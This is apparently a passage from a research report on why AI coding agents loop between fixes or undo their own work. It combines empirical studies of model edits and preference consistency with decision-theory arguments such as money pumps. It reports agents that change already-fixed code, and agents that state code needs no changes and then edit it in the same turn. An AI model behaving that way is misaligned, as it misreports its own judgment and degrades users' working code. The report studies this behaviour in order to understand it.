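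Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, estimated both probabilities for two small models, using 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. In each round, the model looked for bugs in a program and changed the program if it found one. The altered program became the input for the next round. The prompt contained no description of the contest problem, no test results and no history, so the model had to infer the program's purpose from the code.

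When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and could make one edit per round, it broke a correct program 29.3% of the time and repaired a broken one 6.2% of the time. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, another round would do harm on average if more than 17% of the programs were already correct. When the model started from incorrect programs and rewrote whole files, it repaired 10.1% of broken programs and broke 7.3% of correct ones, which raises the threshold to 58%. These rates come from greedy decoding and were lower when the researchers added randomness.

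Some programs ended up in endless cycles. In one, the model changed the expression l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round. Each time, it gave an explanation that contradicted its edit. The cycle could not end because the model had no history and always chose the most likely output, so it would make the same edit whenever it was given the same program. This counts as a reversal in this report, but without that history the model could not detect that it was undoing its own change.

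Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that distinguished programs it judged buggy from those it judged correct. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program but repaired none of the wrong ones. Suppression did not make the model better at recognising which programs needed editing.

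Agents can also make unnecessary changes when they could easily check that none are needed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the official fix for each bug. The agents could run the code, and the fix was the most recent entry in the project's change history. They still changed program code in 35–65% of cases, depending on the model. Many never tried to reproduce the bug. Others recognised that it had already been fixed but edited the code anyway.

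Instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini left working code alone. With only the bug report, it did so in 60.5% of cases. This fell to 47.5% when it was told to reproduce the bug first, but rose to 88.5% when it was also told that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix. The model could evidently tell that the code worked, but it was much more likely to act on that finding when told it could leave the code alone.

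When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the official fix with an incorrect or incomplete one, the same instruction increased how often GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone, from 77.3% to 93.6% of cases. A narrower request may avoid some of this trade-off. According to *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), asking GPT-5.5 for minimal edits cut its score for excess changes from 0.30 to 0.16, while its rate of correct repairs rose from 82.3% to 83.3%.

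Gloaguen and colleagues counted any change to program code, even if the program still worked, so some of the unnecessary edits they counted may have done no damage. The agents also started from other people's code, not their own. These results therefore show a tendency that could lead agents to spoil their own fixes, but not how often it does.

### Refactoring that the agent considers unnecessary

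Jiang and colleagues studied code that agents wrote themselves. Five models worked on 60 small programs, and a simulated user asked for refactoring ten times in a row. The full conversation history was available throughout. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

The models differed widely in how much of their own work they undid. On the programs that implement standard algorithms, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 classes or methods that it had added earlier, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5. The models restored deleted code less often. GPT-5.4-mini did so about 1.3 times per program, and the two Claude models about once in every 50 programs. The agents kept their history, so lost context probably does not explain these reversals.

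By standard measures of code quality, most of the improvement came in the first turn. Later turns mainly added code and made classes more dependent on one another. The agents did not receive these measurements, but they sometimes said that the code needed no further work. Jiang and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.8 said this, it edited the code in the same turn 71.7% of the time on student coursework and 24.3% of the time on the algorithm programs.

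These percentages may be too high because the researchers identified the statements with a keyword detector. They checked the detector by treating every turn without an edit as a true stop and every other turn as a false alarm. Its published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 597 turns, of which about 167 contained edits. The analysis therefore counts those 167 turns both as detector errors and as agents contradicting themselves. Some are probably real contradictions, but others could be harmless remarks, such as saying that the code was already in good shape apart from one small change.

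Agents also resumed editing after declining to make changes. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 was the first to stop, after about three turns on average, but its later edits added up to 6.7 times the length of the original program. Each of these edits followed a new request from the user. An agent that gives more weight to a repeated request than to its own view of the code may be too compliant, but it isn't necessarily acting against its own standards.

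Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the programs still worked after the changes, so it is also unclear how much working code the agents lost. A deleted method could have been useful, unnecessary or wrong.

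## The view that loops are sequential incoherence: losses an agent inflicts on itself

Decision theorists have mostly studied self-inflicted losses through stories in which someone else gains, because that gain makes it obvious that the agent gave something up for nothing. The best known is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed in 1955.

### The money pump

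Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic choosing between three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank matters more to her than an extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige.

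The dean knows this and charges $20 a swap. She swaps contract A for C, then C for B, then B for A. Each swap gives her a contract she prefers to the one she holds, yet after three swaps she has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

Her preferences form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y. She must also care enough about each difference to pay for it. She pays for the last swap only if A⁻ ≻ B, where A⁻ is contract A with $20 less in her pocket. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. The loss need not be money, since A⁻ only has to be worse than A in some respect she cares about and otherwise the same.

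He adds that a money pump proves irrationality only if the victim knows in advance which offers are coming, since a rational agent can lose to a better-informed trader. The victim's preferences must also stay the same throughout.

### The same loss without a trader

An agent that can switch approaches at any time can cause its own losses, without anyone offering it trades. Suppose a coding agent has 60 steps left and three ways to fix a bug: rewrite the parser (A), restructure one function (B) or add a small patch (C). Each would take 20 uninterrupted steps. Switching takes another 4 steps, because the agent has to restore files, reread code and rerun tests. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first option is more thorough and only slightly riskier. But it prefers C to A, because a full rewrite is much riskier than a patch.

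If the agent follows these preferences, it goes from A to C to B and back to A, using 12 steps per circuit. After three circuits it has 24 steps left, enough to finish any one of the fixes, but after the fourth it has 12, too few for any of them. This is self-pumping, because the agent has used up the steps it needed and no one else has benefited.

Alternating between just two fixes, as in the invented date-parser run, can't come from a cycle of this kind. On Gustafsson's definition, preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A. An agent that keeps swapping the two must therefore rank them differently depending on which one is in place. This could happen if the current fix's failures appear more recently in the context than the other's. Such a ranking is a context-dependent preference, and we would need measurements to tell whether models have them.

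A cycle can also arise from harms too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,000 settings. Each week he may raise it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher. Yet he would rather be at zero than in agony at the top setting with the fortune he would have made.

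A coding agent with a working patch could face a similar choice. One more check uses only 1% of a 100-step budget and might find a bug, so at every step the agent prefers another check to submitting. Each check is reasonable on its own, but the agent can use up all its steps this way and never submit, which it considers worse than submitting right away.

Gustafsson does not accept that, when nobody profits, ending up with less than one could have had is enough to show irrationality. That standard would count sensible people as irrational when they face some infinite series of offers. In his example, a trader offers someone more and more money, so each acceptance looks like a gain, but if the person accepts every offer, the trader takes all the money back and charges a fee. Runs with a step limit contain no infinite series, so this objection gives little reason to doubt that self-pumping in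 them is irrational.

He also points out that someone who pays and ends up with a different item may still prefer it to the one they started with. The clearest cases of self-pumping are therefore runs that return to the same approach with fewer steps left.

### Options the agent cannot rank

An agent can cause itself the same kind of loss even if its preferences contain no cycle. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with the biblical story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Obeying would show submission to God, and refusing would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes these values are too different to weigh against each other, so neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either.

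Abraham may therefore reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he may just as reasonably turn back, because he still can't rank Isaac's life against submission to God. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so turning back is definitely worse than never having left home, even though neither choice was worse than its alternative when he made it.

A slight improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better one, but it may not settle the choice between options that an agent can't rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day to the holiday doesn't settle the matter, so the two weren't equally good to begin with.

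This explains why an agent that considers fixes A and B equally good should not loop, since it has no reason to spend 4 steps swapping them. An agent that can't rank the fixes may still swap, because the 4 extra steps don't settle the choice, just as the extra day doesn't settle it for Kay.

Suppose A is now a small patch and B a rewrite that would handle more date formats but might break something. The agent starts on the patch with 60 steps left, moves to the rewrite and returns to the patch with 52. The patch with 52 steps left is worse than the patch with 60, but the agent can't rank either against the rewrite. Each time it considers a switch, it weighs only the 4 steps that switch would use, not the steps it has already spent switching, because those are gone whatever it does. If the agent picks at random on ten occasions, it will switch about five times and lose about 20 steps.

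Cyclic preferences require an agent to go back to an earlier option, while unranked options only permit it. Gustafsson considers this a poor way to exploit anyone, because the victim might stop halfway with something no worse than what they had. A looping agent has no exploiter, and its loss depends on how often it happens to go back.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

How much an agent loses also depends on how it accounts for its own future choices. A naive agent starts on the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will later abandon it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices, working backwards from the last one, and allows for them in its plan. A resolute agent sticks to its plan even when it would otherwise now choose differently.

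Suppose the agent in the date-parser run always prefers the fix it isn't working on, strongly enough to give up more than the 4 steps a switch takes. Staying with a fix means finishing and submitting it, and the budget leaves room for only two more switches. The agent is now working on fix A.

| Way of choosing | The agent's reasoning on fix A | What it then does | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The best plan is to switch to B and finish it | Switches to B, forms the opposite plan, switches back and submits A | 8 |
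| Sophisticated | After switching to B, it would only switch back | Submits A | 0 |
| Resolute | The best plan is to switch to B and finish it | Switches to B, keeps to the plan and submits B | 4 |

With room for three switches, the sophisticated agent would make one and stop. It doesn't return to a fix it has left in either case. Gustafsson calls an agent myopic if it makes no plans and treats each decision as its only one. A myopic agent would loop just like the naive agent.

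An agent with foresight avoids the loop but can still lose money. Gustafsson designed a money pump that works on sophisticated agents with cyclic preferences. The academic holds contract A, and the dean first offers to leave her alone for a fee. If she refuses, he offers her B, and if she refuses that, he offers her C. She knows that she would accept C at the end, since she prefers it to A. Her second decision is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her first decision is then between B and A⁻, which is A minus the fee, so she pays the fee. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

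A coding agent with cyclic preferences might waste 4 steps locking in fix A so that it can't switch to another fix later, yet never loop. Loops are therefore better evidence that an agent lacks foresight than that its preferences form a cycle.

Philosophers disagree about whether resolute choice is rational. Gustafsson argues that it isn't, because a past decision gives no reason to act against what one now prefers, all things considered. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue, by contrast, that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns, which sometimes means keeping to a plan. Michael Bratman also gives plans rational weight.

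### When going back makes sense

Whether a particular switch is worth making depends on three quantities. Let r_A and r_B be the agent's estimates of the steps it still needs to finish fix A and fix B, and let s be the number of steps a switch costs. If the agent only wants to finish soon, leaving A for B makes sense only if

r_B + s < r_A

and returning to A makes sense only if

r_A + s < r_B

If the estimates haven't changed between the two switches, adding the two conditions gives r_A + r_B + 2s < r_A + r_B, which requires 2s < 0. A switch can't take a negative number of steps, so at least one of the two switches was a mistake.

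Any progress on B makes returning to A harder to justify. If the agent has done p steps of useful work on B, then r_B has fallen by p, and the two conditions together require 2s + p < 0. If the agent also removed part of fix A when it left, it has to redo that part, which raises r_A and makes returning even harder to justify.

The same reasoning shows how far the agent's estimates must shift to justify switching back. Suppose it expects A to need 20 more steps and B to need 12, with s = 4. Leaving A saves 4 steps (20 − 12 − 4). Returning makes sense only if the estimates then shift in A's favour by more than 12 steps, which is the 4 saved plus 8 for two switches. If the agent tests B, sees three failures and raises its estimate for B from 12 to 30, the shift is 18 steps. It should then return to A, which would take 24 steps including the switch. Leaving A a second time would take 34 steps,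 compared with 20 for staying. Only further evidence could justify that, and the agent in the date-parser run had none.

The test needs one correction, because an agent can sensibly visit B just to find out how hard it is. Suppose A needs 30 steps, while B needs either 10 or 60 with equal probability. B needs 35 on average, so switching for good would take 39 steps on average, including 4 for the switch. But if two steps of work on B reveal which case holds, the agent can try B and return to A if B turns out to be long. This plan takes 27 steps on average (4 for the switch, 2 for the trial, then either 8 more on B or 34 to go back and finish A). Half the time, it produces the sequence A, B, A. It doesn't justify another visit to B once the agent knows that B is long.

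Returning to an earlier option therefore makes sense only if the agent has new information or its values have changed. Otherwise the agent has made an error or forgotten something. An agent that can't rank A and B is a partial exception, because it has no single scale on which to compare them. But it loops only if it switches without a positive reason, which the test rules out.

### The case for incoherence

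The derivation strongly supports the view that loops are incoherent, because it applies to almost any goal. An agent may care about thoroughness or safety as well as speed, but if it can score each fix on a single scale that includes the loss from switching, no fixed pair of scores makes both switches worthwhile. An observer therefore needs to know only that the agent's values and information stayed the same between the switches, not what those values are.

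A looping agent's losses are also harder to excuse than those of a money pump's victim, because the agent proposes every switch itself and no better-informed trader is exploiting it. It can usually read its step limit, and it can take into account that it will be free to switch again later. If its goal is a working fix within that limit, using up its steps on switches is a loss by its own standards.

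Some recorded reversals, such as those in Jiang and colleagues' refactoring runs, are hard to explain by lost context. But the agents in those runs may have taken each repeated request as new evidence that the user was dissatisfied.

The claim that a loop is sequentially incoherent is about the agent's series of choices. It is weaker than the claim that the agent's preferences are cyclic, the fault that money-pump arguments are meant to expose. Several of the objections apply only to the stronger claim.

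### Inferring preferences from behaviour

An agent's switches do not show what it prefers. *A confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion of decision theory, includes a contributor's argument that an agent can pay for every step of a cycle and still be rational, because it may care about whole histories, such as spending time in one state and then in another. For example, someone who pays for a round trip ends up back home but has not been money-pumped.

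Gustafsson responds that if we can distinguish outcomes however we like, no behaviour could count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This works well for a coding agent. A user who wants a working date parser has no reason to value a history in which the agent alternated between fixes, and it is hard to see why the agent would. But this answer partly replaces the agent's standards with the user's. Better evidence would be a run in which the agent itself wrote that fix A was closer to working and then removed it without learning anything new. Even then, what a model writes may not reflect what determined its choice.

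Alternation may also mean that the agent has no preference. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* treats choosing at random between two options as a sign of this, since an agent that preferred one would pick it every time. On this reading, a run that goes A, B, A, B resembles Abraham's case more than the academic's. But software usually samples a model's output, so a model might lean towards the better fix and still sometimes produce the other. Slightly improving one fix would help show whether the agent can compare the two, as it did with Kay. If the agent then chose the improved fix almost every time, it evidently could.

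Estimation errors can also make an agent switch back and forth, even if its preferences are stable. Suppose both fixes need 20 more steps, and the agent estimates each of them afresh at every decision, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 steps. If switching takes 4 steps, the other fix will look worth switching to about 29% of the time. In ten decisions, the agent will switch about three times and waste 11 or 12 steps.

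Here the agent's preferences are coherent, but its sequence of choices still leaves it worse off. Whether this counts as sequential incoherence depends on whether the agent could have done better with the information it had. If it kept its old estimates and averaged ten of them for each fix, the chance of a mistaken switch would fall to about 4%. The agent is wasting information if it has access to those estimates and ignores them, but if it has no access to them, it is making the best guess it can at each step.

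### One agent or a series of agents

Talk of an agent's own standards assumes one agent throughout the run. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, question this for language-model agents. The underlying model has no memory, varies by chance, and may react strongly to small changes in wording. Supplying the history as text makes its behaviour more consistent, but any continuity then depends on how somebody selects and summarises that text. If the history is incomplete or altered, the agent may lose or reverse earlier decisions.

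Some philosophers deny that even a person is a single decision-maker over time. Hedden, in *Time-slice rationality*, argues that judgments of rationality should treat a person at two different times much as they would treat two different people. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies this idea to losses that build up over a series of choices. On this view, the person at the later time chooses only the next action, not the whole series, and has no duty to save a plan that someone else began. If the combined result is bad, two decision-makers produced it and neither fully controlled it.

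Taken at face value, this would mean that a loop is no more irrational than two programmers on different shifts undoing each other's work. Each may have acted sensibly on the notes they had, but their employer still paid for work that was undone.

One reply is that the steps of a run have much more in common than two strangers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistency may be unavoidable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns. But in a typical run the same model reads the same task at every step, often even after compaction, so the goal persists even if the reasons for earlier choices are lost.

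The switching-cost test also works without assuming a single agent, because each of its conditions concerns one decision and counts only future costs. If the same estimates were available when A was abandoned and when it was resumed, at least one of those decisions was bad when it was made. If the estimates differed because the context had changed, both decisions may have been good, and the fault lies in what information was carried from one step to the other. Whether the steps belong to the same agent therefore matters less than what information was available at each. An agent with imperfect recall may loop without making a bad decision at any single step.

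DiGiovanni's position also allows for prevention. An earlier decision-maker can decline a switch because it predicts that a later one will reverse it, as the sophisticated agent does. It can also bind its successor, but an intention alone isn't binding. When a coding agent writes "finish fix A" in its notes, it still has to decide at the next step whether to follow them.

### Thornley's rule and the record it needs

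Thornley has proposed that an agent that has turned down an option should never choose anything it considers worse than that option. This rule would stop unranked options from causing losses. Abraham turned down staying at home with Isaac, so he may not turn back at the foot of the mountain, which he considers worse. The coding agent gave up the patch when it had 60 steps left, so it may not return to the patch with only 52 left, and it stays with the rewrite after switching once.

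The rule never forces such an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all its options in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between P and Q. It prefers P to Q, but the rule excludes P because P is worse than X. Since X ≻ P and P ≻ Q, transitivity gives X ≻ Q, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that had foreseen this would never have turned down X.

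When preferences form a cycle, the rule still stops the pump, but the academic would have to refuse an option she prefers to the one she holds. After swapping A for C, she would have to turn down the second swap, C for B, because B is worse than A.

Gustafsson objects that, at the moment of choice, the agent has no reason to follow the rule. It can no longer have X whatever it chooses, and the option the rule excludes is no worse than the others that remain. His money-pump arguments assume Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. Gustafsson replies that an agent may remember X, but the memory gives it no reason to avoid an option that is now as good as any other.

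This objection carries less weight for someone designing a coding agent. A designer chooses a rule before the run begins, when no steps have been wasted yet, and can choose one that avoids wasting them even if the agent has no independent reason to follow it at any single step.

Uncertainty is a more practical problem, because a debugging agent rarely knows how its options will turn out. Suppose it leaves the patch for the rewrite and then finds that the rewrite fails three tests. Both remaining options are now worse than the patch was with 60 steps left. Taken literally, the rule forbids the agent to continue with the rewrite or go back to the patch.

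Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule that avoids this by comparing whole plans. The agent may choose any acceptable plan still available, unless that plan was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with foresight is safe from such losses even under uncertainty. Under a rule of this kind, "try the rewrite, and go back if it fails its tests" can count as a single plan, so an agent that goes back as planned need not break the rule.

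Both rules require the agent to know what it has turned down. Two runs could each have a half-finished patch and 52 steps left. In the first, the agent has worked only on the patch. In the second, it gave up the patch for the rewrite and is now considering going back to it. Thornley's rule allows the agent to work on the patch in the first run but not in the second. If compaction has left the same context in both runs, the agent can't tell them apart, so it can't reliably follow the rule in both.

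The record could be short. It would have to list each approach the agent gave up, when the agent gave it up and how promising it looked at the time. The current files don't contain this information, and compaction may drop it.

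## Whether model choices reverse with order, framing and context

A language model's choice between two options can change with their order or the wording of the question. Cyclic preferences, the fault that money-pump arguments target, seem to be rarer. Nearly all the evidence comes from single questions, so it shows that an agent's preferences could be unstable enough to cause loops, but not that they actually cause them.

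### Choices that no single ordering explains

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose one item from each pair. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs.

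A model's choice may depend on which option comes first, how the question is worded or how the options are labelled. To control for this, the researchers presented every pair of options in both orders and with four wordings, and labelled the options with random letters.

They then tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Let p(A, B) be the share of answers in which the model picks A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, the rule requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of those two shares. A model with a single preference ordering and some random noise would obey this rule, because A and C are further apart in its ordering than A and B or B and C, so it should mix them up less often.

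A model that switches between two orderings can break the rule without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it follows A ≻ B ≻ C 70% of the time and B ≻ C ≻ A the other 30%. It picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C every time, so the rule requires it to pick A over C every time, but it does so only 70% of the time. Its preferences aren't cyclic, because it usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C. Failing the test therefore shows that a single noisy ordering can't explain the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model's preferences are cyclic.

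Chawla and colleagues simulated the violations that a single noisy ordering would produce by chance, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. The models' answers contained more violations than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately. Some violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

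The average violation was small. With wording and order held fixed, p(A, C) fell short of the rule by 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points more than expected from noise. The excess was smallest for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and largest for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

### Counting the orderings

To explain these violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several orderings:

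p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the probability of using ordering k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering, αₖ is the probability of choosing at random with even odds, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The effective number of orderings is exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). It equals 1 if the model always uses the same ordering, 2 if it uses two equally often, and 1.84 if it splits 70–30 between two.

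| Task | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.00 | 4.89 |
| Half-lives | 1.00 | 4.08 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| Jokes | 3.12 | 1.64 |

The model with far more orderings on the moral dilemmas has fewer on jokes, although the fitting procedure worked poorly for DeepSeek's jokes. The number of orderings is evidently not a fixed trait of a model. The figure of 4.89 is less exact than it looks, because the researchers allowed at most five orderings, and in simulated data their method reliably recovered up to four but not five.

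The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though some counts for those two were high, such as 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on cities.

Some of the orderings reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. For a coding agent, such confusion may matter more than conflicting values, because whether a fix will work is a factual question.

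The mixture account does not fully explain Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas. One ordering was enough to fit them, yet Gemma still broke the transitivity rule by 3.3 percentage points more than noise would predict. No single ordering in the fitted model can produce that excess, with or without coin flips. One possible explanation is that a model might compare one pair of people by age and another by whether they were crossing legally. A coding agent could likewise compare two fixes on thoroughness and another two on risk, as in the earlier example of cyclic preferences.

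### Position and menu effects in economic choices

Models' choices were much more transitive when the options were simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. When Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 85.7% of cases. Four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in every case.

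The same models often failed a simpler test, in which they chose between two identical portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would pick each half the time. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B picked the same letter almost every time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, with a score equivalent to 58–42. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option.

Buchanan and Foster averaged each model's answers over both orders to remove this bias before testing transitivity. An agent's answers aren't averaged this way during a run, because its context presents the options in one order at a time. A model with a high transitivity score could therefore still reverse its choice when that order changes.

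Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. Gemma 4 31B's score on this test corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, compared with a change of about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Debugging agents accumulate inferior options too, because each failed fix may stay in the context. A failed fix could in principle change which of two remaining fixes the agent chooses.

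Order, framing and context reverse a choice only when the options are close, according to Buchanan and Foster. Two fixes of similar quality would be close, but switching takes extra work, which makes the fix already in place the better one. The order of the options would have to influence an agent more than that extra work does to make it switch.

### Prices that depend on the question

How much a model values one option over another can depend on how someone asks. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

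A model's estimates of what someone would pay for each of two options should agree with its estimate of the price change that would make them equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $200 for a room listed at $150, and up to $260 for one listed at $220. The first room is the better deal by $10, so the second would have to become $10 cheaper to match it. If the model instead estimates that the second could cost $15 more and still match the first, its two answers rank the rooms in opposite order.

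For each of the six models, no single set of values could reproduce all the answers. The best-fitting values missed by 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Each model clearly favoured opposite options under the two kinds of question in only one to six of 48 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had six such reversals, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B had one each.

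Errors in how much better one option looks are more common than errors in which option looks better, and they could still make an agent switch. If switching from fix A to fix B takes 4 steps, an agent that expects B to save 3 steps should stay with A. If its estimate later rises to 6, it should switch, although B looked better both times.

### Moral rankings that depend on order

Presentation order had its largest effect in a study of moral judgements. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers tested each model on six sets of scenarios in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output,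 so random sampling did not affect the results.

A single ordering matched the models' majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. Only eight sets met a stricter test, in which the model had to follow the ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2, the most consistent model.

Swapping the order of the two scenarios in each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 cases, producing a different ranking or a different failure of transitivity. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for only three of its six sets.

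Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings exactly fitted just 13 of the 60 sets. This does not necessarily contradict Chawla and colleagues, who tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single ordering does. For example, if a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only 95% of the time, no mixture fits exactly, although one could still predict the choices well.

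Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can make answers look ordered when they aren't. When they averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, a mixture fitted four of the five models, and those four appeared to share almost the same ranking. But none of their averaged rankings matched the ranking from any individual set. This is a reason for caution about the orderings that Chawla and colleagues found, because their main analysis pools answers across wordings and orders. Their finding that one noisy ordering is not enough doesn't depend on pooling.

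### Waiting for a larger reward over 20 steps

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closer to an agent's situation by testing whether a model sticks with a choice over time. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait, and it received 2 if it waited through all 20.

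The researchers collected 84,540 trajectories from eight models. They varied the persona the agent had to adopt, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting. They report that 17.6% of agents claimed the reward early. The 14,025 early claims are 16.6% of all trajectories, so the published percentage may be an average across conditions.

Not all of these claims show inconsistency. About 6% of agents took the reward at the first step, so they never chose to wait. The other 11% or so waited at least once and then gave up. Giving up near the end is especially hard to explain by stable preferences, because the larger reward is closer than when the agent chose to wait for it.

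At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult, and 5.60 times as high for agents playing a senior. When the researchers removed the persona instructions, nearly all agents waited to the end. Much of the early claiming may therefore come from agents following an instruction to act like someone impatient. The models also differed greatly. The analysis of agents' stated reasons for claiming early includes 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and only 15 from GPT-4o mini.

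Requiring agents to question themselves did not help. At each step, they had about 10% higher odds of claiming than agents for which self-questioning was optional.

The results are evidence against frequent, independent changes of preference, at least in a task this simple. About 82% of runs reached the end, compared with the 0.08% (0.7²⁰) expected if an agent had an independent 30% chance of favouring the immediate reward at every step. However, an agent could also reach the end by copying its earlier answers, since waiting means giving the same reply 20 times.

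The experiment can't show an agent switching back and forth, because claiming the reward ends the run.

### How often two orderings would make an agent switch

An invented example shows how often an agent could switch if the ordering varied between decisions. Suppose a coding agent sees one of two orderings, drawn at random for each decision. The first has probability 0.7 and leads it to choose fix A. The second has probability 0.3 and leads it to choose fix B. Two adjacent decisions then differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A run of 20 decisions has 19 adjacent pairs, so it contains about 8 switches on average. If each switch wastes 4 steps, the run wastes about 32 steps.

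An agent with a single, noisy preference ordering would make the same number of switches if it picked A 70% of the time, so counting switches can't show whether an agent has a single ordering.

The example also assumes that the agent ignores its earlier choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) includes the influence of the last choice when predicting a model's actions in games of up to five rounds. It adds a term b to the score of whichever action the model took last. This multiplies the odds of repeating that action by eᵇ, so a positive b makes repetition more likely and a negative b makes switching more likely.

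The table applies this idea to the invented agent.

| Effect of the visible history | Average switches in 20 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Makes the odds of repeating the last choice 5 times higher | 2 or 3 |
| Makes the odds of repeating the last choice 5 times lower | 15 |
| Keeps the agent on the first ordering it draws | 0 |

A history could reduce switching if it contains the agent's reasons for its current approach, or if the model tends to continue patterns in its context. In the last row, no run switches fixes, but 30% of runs would use fix B throughout, so the model would look inconsistent only when runs are compared.

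A history could also increase switching, for example if the current fix's recent failures make the other fix look better. Position bias could have the same effect. If the scaffold lists the current fix last and the model favours whichever comes first, each switch would put the abandoned fix first, and the model would favour it again. The agent would then go back and forth even if it had learned nothing new about either fix.

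### From single questions to agent runs

An agent choosing between fixes is in a different situation from the models in these studies. Most of the studies asked each question in a fresh context, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers or try to be consistent with them. Changing an answer also had no penalty, whereas an agent uses up steps when it switches fixes.

Several of the studies also forced the model to choose. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to pick between two options, especially in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random. In such cases, a forced answer hides the model's lack of preference. A coding agent in the same position may be able to avoid choosing by continuing with its current fix or gathering more evidence.

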